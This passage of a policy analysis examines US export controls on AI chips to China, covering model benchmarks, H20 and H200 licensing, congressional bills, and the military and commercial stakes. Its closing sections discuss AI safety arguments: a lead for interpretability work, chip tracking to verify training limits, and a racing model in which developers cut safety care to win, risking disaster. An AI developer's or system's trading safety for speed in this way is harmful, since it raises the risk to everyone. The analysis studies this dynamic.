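Talent seems less important. Chan notes that up to half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese, although some of them work for American companies.

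Companies that face no controls offer a rough comparison. The French company Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet its best model scored 142.5 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, when Moonshot's scored 151. By mid-August, Meta's best model had reached 155.2 and xAI's 156.2, both below K3 but within the margin of error. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored above K3.

The American lead in the summer of 2026 was mostly the lead of two companies. Other companies with far more compute than Moonshot had done no better, so having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a leading model. Moonshot could still have gained from more compute, since a company that gets this far on rented chips might make the best use of it.

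Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, and that Chinese companies have stayed close through some mixture of efficiency, smuggling, renting and distillation. The controls do seem to have caused a delay, but nobody has a defensible estimate of its length. Anything from one month to six would fit the evidence so far.

### One good model and enough chips to use it

Benchmarks measure how well a model answers but not how many people it can serve. If two companies have equally good models and one has ten times the compute, it can answer ten times as many questions or run ten times as many agents, including agents that work on its next model. A country with less compute could match its rivals on every benchmark and still get much less out of AI.

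The chip shortage is easiest to see in Chinese AI development. Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said that its cloud growth would slow over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). American cloud companies are also short of chips, but few expect to wait until 2028.

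The chip restrictions have had much less effect on companies that only apply AI. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a Chinese education firm said that few such companies train their own models, and that those that do don't need very powerful chips. Open weights also ease the problem, because anyone abroad can run a Chinese model on their own hardware, so Chinese companies can reach foreign users without needing chips to serve them. But the companies give up most of the revenue that would pay for more chips.

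### What the November 2026 rule may reveal

A sound test of the controls would compare Chinese developers that a rule hit hard with similar ones that it barely touched, using private benchmarks chosen beforehand. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad allows the closest comparison of this kind so far, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend on rented chips far more than DeepSeek does. If compute matters as much as supporters of the controls say, Moonshot's models should fall behind DeepSeek's during 2027.

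Early reports suggest delays. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the values learned in training), in November, but the release may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

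The rule can't explain much of Zhipu's delay so far, because existing providers have until February to get licences. One of the people blamed part of the delay on the new barriers to distillation. Large models often run late for ordinary reasons too. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a quarter of the planned size, which it says matches models of two to three trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, efficiency is making up for more of the shortage than the simple model suggests.

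The main complication is that the crackdown on distillation is hitting the same companies at the same time. Lin reports that Kyle Chan told VOA the crackdown's effects should appear first, in the smaller updates that companies make by refining an existing model, while the loss of rented compute should delay the big training runs behind new flagship models. Slow updates early in the year would therefore suggest that the distillation crackdown is the cause, while a late flagship would suggest the loss of compute.

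The rule's effect will be hard to measure for other reasons too. There are only a handful of companies to compare, and DeepSeek can learn from Moonshot's published models, so harm to Moonshot may spread to DeepSeek. BIS may also license some of the rentals. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, Moonshot could recover quickly, and the rule would have caused only a short delay while giving Huawei a new customer.

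Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally arrive around January 2027. If K4 comes out then and stays within five months of the best American models, the shortage matters less than supporters of the controls think. If it arrives in summer 2027, well behind those models, while DeepSeek keeps to its usual pace, that will be the best evidence yet that the controls slow Chinese models.

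## The dispute over selling weaker chips to China

The controls may delay Chinese AI, but they also reduce American chipmakers' sales and give Chinese companies a reason to replace them. When Nvidia asked to sell China chips weaker than its best, Washington had to decide whether the delay was worth these drawbacks. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December approved the H200, a much stronger chip. A year later, Congress is close to taking much of the decision away from the president.

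### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that officials feared the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, almost as much as its H20 sales that quarter.

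The administration changed its mind about three months later. In August, Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that Nvidia would get its licences in return for 15% of its H20 sales in China, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. By then Beijing was telling companies not to buy the H20, citing security. In September its internet regulator reportedly ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, suggests that Beijing was more likely protecting its own chipmakers and holding out for something better.

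On 8 December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, if the US government got 25% of the sales. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its total processing performance (TPP) is also 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as a tariff on imports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States for inspection before going to China, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains. Khawam notes that critics still question whether the tariff is legal. The Congressional Research Service reports a broader worry among former officials that Washington is trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, something it used to refuse when Beijing asked.

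### The January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into effect on 15 January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences for these chips, but now reviews each application on its merits. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's specifications give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have based the limit on an existing chip, as they did with the A100 in 2022.

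Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out what an exporter must certify:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, so nobody can design a new one for China.
- Selling it to China won't delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of that chip to China won't exceed half of what American customers have received.
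- The buyer isn't a banned organisation, and it screens its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory has tested the chips before each shipment.

The laboratory test is easy to enforce, but it measures only what a chip can do, not who will use it. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the think tank CNAS, whom Khawam cites, found "significant verification challenges" in the promises about buyers, because a company can move chips once they are inside China. The quantity limit is easier to check but generous. Khawam calculates that it would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. The limit won't grow much, because American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips.

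Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the rule by arguing that controls should change as technology does. He said in a BIS press release that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Approved chips and delivered chips

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export law to publish the licence records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, as Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports. The records name these buyers, among others:

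| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 |
| DiDi | About 100,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Tencent's total was 75,000 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD, and ByteDance's was about the same. BIS may therefore have capped each buyer at 75,000 chips per supplier.

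An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approved chips come to at least 880,000 H100e. That is about as much compute as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, according to Outlook India. His percentage is right for the current list, but Business Today notes that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD weren't on it when BIS approved their chips. Tencent, whose share was 17%, was already listed.

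Few of these chips have reached China. None had arrived by May, and in July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, a figure that includes chips other than H200s, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even at a low price of $20,000 a chip, that would be only 120,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

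Beijing now seems to be the larger obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government won't approve large imports, although several big internet companies have each received about 10,000. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips would be worth at least $12 billion. Nvidia may not have booked the sales yet, or CNA's unnamed sources may have overstated the number.

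Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

### What lost sales cost American companies

The first argument for selling the chips is economic. Nvidia said in January that H200 sales would support American jobs and manufacturing, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Supporters add that the revenue pays for research into next-generation chips.

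*Decoupling Risks* estimates what American companies would lose if they could no longer sell any chips to China, including ordinary chips for phones and cars. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that gets funding from technology companies. In the first year, the companies would lose $77 billion, about a quarter of their revenue. ITIF assumes that they would keep spending 17.7% of revenue on research, so research spending would fall by about $14 billion. The industry would also support over 80,000 fewer jobs.

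The United States has done nothing close to this. In ITIF's mildest case, companies lose a tenth of their Chinese sales and cut research spending by about $1 billion. The model also assumes that foreign rivals can take over the lost sales, but the foreign direct product rule applies to most of the companies that could make a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

By ITIF's method, the H200 would support research worth 17.7% of $2.4 billion, or about $425 million a quarter. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the same three months. Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion. Research worth 17.7% of that would be about $9 billion, which Nvidia currently earns in profit in less than two weeks, so a lack of money is not what limits its research.

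Nvidia may not lose the full value of a blocked sale. Memory and packaging have limited how many AI chips it can make, so when it can't sell a chip in China, it can often use the parts for one it sells elsewhere. The January rule is supposed to allow only sales that don't reduce supply to American customers. If BIS enforces that condition strictly, sales to China will add to Nvidia's revenue, but not by much.

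Other American suppliers had a harder time. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares lost about $130 billion in value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. The fall in share prices reflects what investors expected, not what the companies eventually lost. But the study is better evidence than ITIF's of what controls have done, and it suggests that the losses fall mainly on companies that, unlike Nvidia, don't have other buyers waiting.

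### Software and the demand for Chinese chips

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that the United States keeps its leverage. Engineers write most AI programs with Nvidia's software, CUDA, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and debugging much of that code. A company that can buy enough Nvidia chips has little reason to do this, but Chinese developers, without enough of them, have begun to. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei's chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026).

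This argument is good in principle, but it depends on Chinese companies trusting the supply. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which gave those companies a strong reason to have an alternative ready. Leverage also works against dependence, because it comes from being able to cut a customer off, and a customer who expects that will look for another supplier.

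Nvidia may also be able to keep Chinese developers using its software without the H200. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. If Nvidia delivers them, these companies will have millions of new chips that run its software. Nvidia's latest forecast includes no data-centre revenue from China, so it may count the cards as graphics sales, or it may not expect to ship them soon.

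Trump's own reason was that the sales would keep American companies ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. Whether that works depends on what limits Chinese production:

Chinese chips sold = the smaller of what customers want and what factories can make

Huawei currently can't make enough chips to meet demand, so losing some customers to Nvidia wouldn't reduce its output. To cut Huawei's sales, Nvidia would have to sell so many chips that demand for Huawei's fell below what it can make. Nvidia and AMD's customers wanted 3.4 million chips in six months, with nearly four times the total compute expected from Huawei's chips for the year. Approving all of them might have reduced Huawei's sales, but only by giving China far more compute than Huawei could.

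Smaller H200 sales could still hurt Huawei by lowering its prices and leaving it less to reinvest. But Beijing has ways to protect it. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes one proposal that would make companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, so imports would increase demand for Chinese chips. Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that by mid-January 2026 Sacks himself had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

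### The case for withholding the chips

The day before Trump's announcement, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published the most detailed argument against the sales, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The paper argues that nearly every American chip sold would add to China's compute, because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand and Beijing would keep supporting those factories whatever Washington did. IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending on Chinese demand and on how much American companies used the 4-bit arithmetic that newer chips can do.

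IFP was right that Beijing would protect its chipmakers. It also expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers because China had no competing chip, but Beijing held the H200 back. McGuire told Khawam's readers in March that this was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". If so, Beijing has kept it up for a long time, even though this has considerably hurt China's AI companies.

The administration replies that the chips on offer are generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). IFP found that this gap matters less than it seems to, because buyers can compensate by using more chips. For training in 8-bit arithmetic, an H200 gave about 70% as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's B300, so a Chinese company could match an American cluster by spending about 50% more. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful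 known clusters mostly used chips of the H200's generation.

The administration's point has become stronger because Nvidia has since released another generation of chips. In 4-bit arithmetic, the H200 gives only about 20% of the B300's training performance per dollar, so H200 buyers would fall much further behind if training moved to that format.

If the goal is to deny China advanced chips, though, the H200's lead over Chinese chips matters more. IFP estimated that the H200 was about 32% ahead of Huawei's 910C in processing and 50% ahead in memory speed. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar predicted in December 2025 that Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards. This year's Ascend 950 does have a lower rating, as he predicted.

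McGuire concluded that no policy could allow substantial sales and still protect American security, because the safeguards would be either too strict to permit many sales or too weak to enforce. So far, the conditions and Beijing's reluctance have kept sales small, which fits the first possibility but leaves both sides' predictions about large sales untested.

### Congress's answer

Congress first considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China. The Senate passed it, but after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, negotiators left it out of the final defence bill, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports.

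Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act goes further. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. Under that version, which Khawam describes, the Commerce Department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving chips such as the H200 for China, and Congress could vote to block the sale. This copies the procedure for arms sales. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales since 1976, but none has stopped a sale, mainly because the president can veto them. The bill's main effect would be to make each approval known as it happened, whereas Mast published this year's approvals six months after BIS granted them.

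The bill's outright bans matter more. Commerce would have to refuse licences for any chip stronger than the H200, and for any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and reached a lower performance threshold. The second ban is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limit, though Nvidia could still design one to fit under the lower threshold. The bill would also cancel existing licences, so the approved H200s still in the United States couldn't go to China.

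Sacks endorsed a description of the bill as an attack on the president's authority. But support for the bill grew in November, after Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over chip smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American officials suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls the claim unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Huang resigned, but the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members.

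By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act in the annual defence bill, alongside the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent. The final text should settle this when congressional leaders publish it.

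### What a few months' lead is worth

The oldest argument for denying China chips is military. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Democrats make the same point by citing export law, under which the United States should restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks).

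A national chip shortage may do little to stop the Chinese military from having a good model, because training one takes only a small share of the country's chips and Beijing can give the military priority. But the shortage would limit how widely the military could use AI. A few months' lead matters less for ships and missiles, which take years to build, than for hacking, where a new model is useful immediately. Kimi K3 also trailed the strongest American models most clearly in hacking this year. Whoever has the stronger model first can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker has one as good.

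The number of chips a country has probably matters more commercially than the age of its best model, because the number of chips limits how many customers its companies can serve. IFP argues that large H200 sales would help Chinese cloud companies win foreign customers from American competitors.

The most ambitious argument is that a lead could decide who controls very powerful AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything, probably by 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get the chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead alone for a while, and they might make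 the lead last because AI could help build better AI.

Amodei has since compared selling these chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", Khawam reports. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from keeping chips away from them, just as Nvidia would gain from selling to them. His threshold also looks less secure now, since China will have about 5 million H100e at the end of 2026, although many companies share them.

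In April 2025 Amodei added a safety reason for the controls in another essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Researchers don't yet understand well how AI models reach their answers. He argued that a lead of a year or two would let American companies use some of that time to work on the problem before building much more powerful systems. The lead so far is only about four to eight months, and the controls may account for only part of that. This would leave little time for such work, and a new release can remove much of the lead, as K3 did in July.

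### Checking a future agreement

Besides securing a lead, chip controls could help safety by making it easier to verify an agreement on AI training. If the United States and China agreed to limit the largest training runs, each would need to check that the other was complying. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips record evidence of what they have trained, and that governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock. Export controls already require records of who bought which chips. The Chip Security Act would add a way to track where chips are. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software, Eastland reports.

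Smuggling makes such checks much less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. That would be enough for dozens of clusters, each able to train a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, and no seller's records would show where the chips are. Refusing to sell chips to China may also make the problem worse over time, because a chip that Nvidia sells openly with location software is easier to count than one that Huawei makes at home. Huawei's uncounted chips are a limited problem as long as it makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. If it catches up, an agreement would need Chinese and American inspectors to trust each other's factories.

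### Whether racing undoes the benefit

Critics reply that trying to stay ahead makes companies less careful, so a longer race could cancel out any time the lead provides. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple model of this. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

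Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader takes care s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own care to just under s − D, which makes winning worth about s − D to it. Losing is worth s × (1 − e). It will therefore race recklessly if s is larger than D ÷ e, so the most care that the leader can take without losing is:

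Leader's care = D ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader can maintain a care level of 0.4. Doubling the lead raises that to 0.8, which supports Amodei's argument. But if the policy that doubles the lead also makes the rivalry twice as bitter, e rises to 1 and care falls back to 0.4. Chip controls plausibly increase both the lead and the bitterness, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

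The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead to be cautious. Companies sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, although it could have sold the model more widely. But D is the lead over the nearest rival, and the nearest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company. On Epoch AI's index, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July were less than a point apart, while K3 was about five points behind the leader. Keeping chips from China does not widen the gap between the American companies. A lead over China would allow more caution only if those companies slowed down together, by agreement or because the government made them, and that lead would limit how long they could do so.
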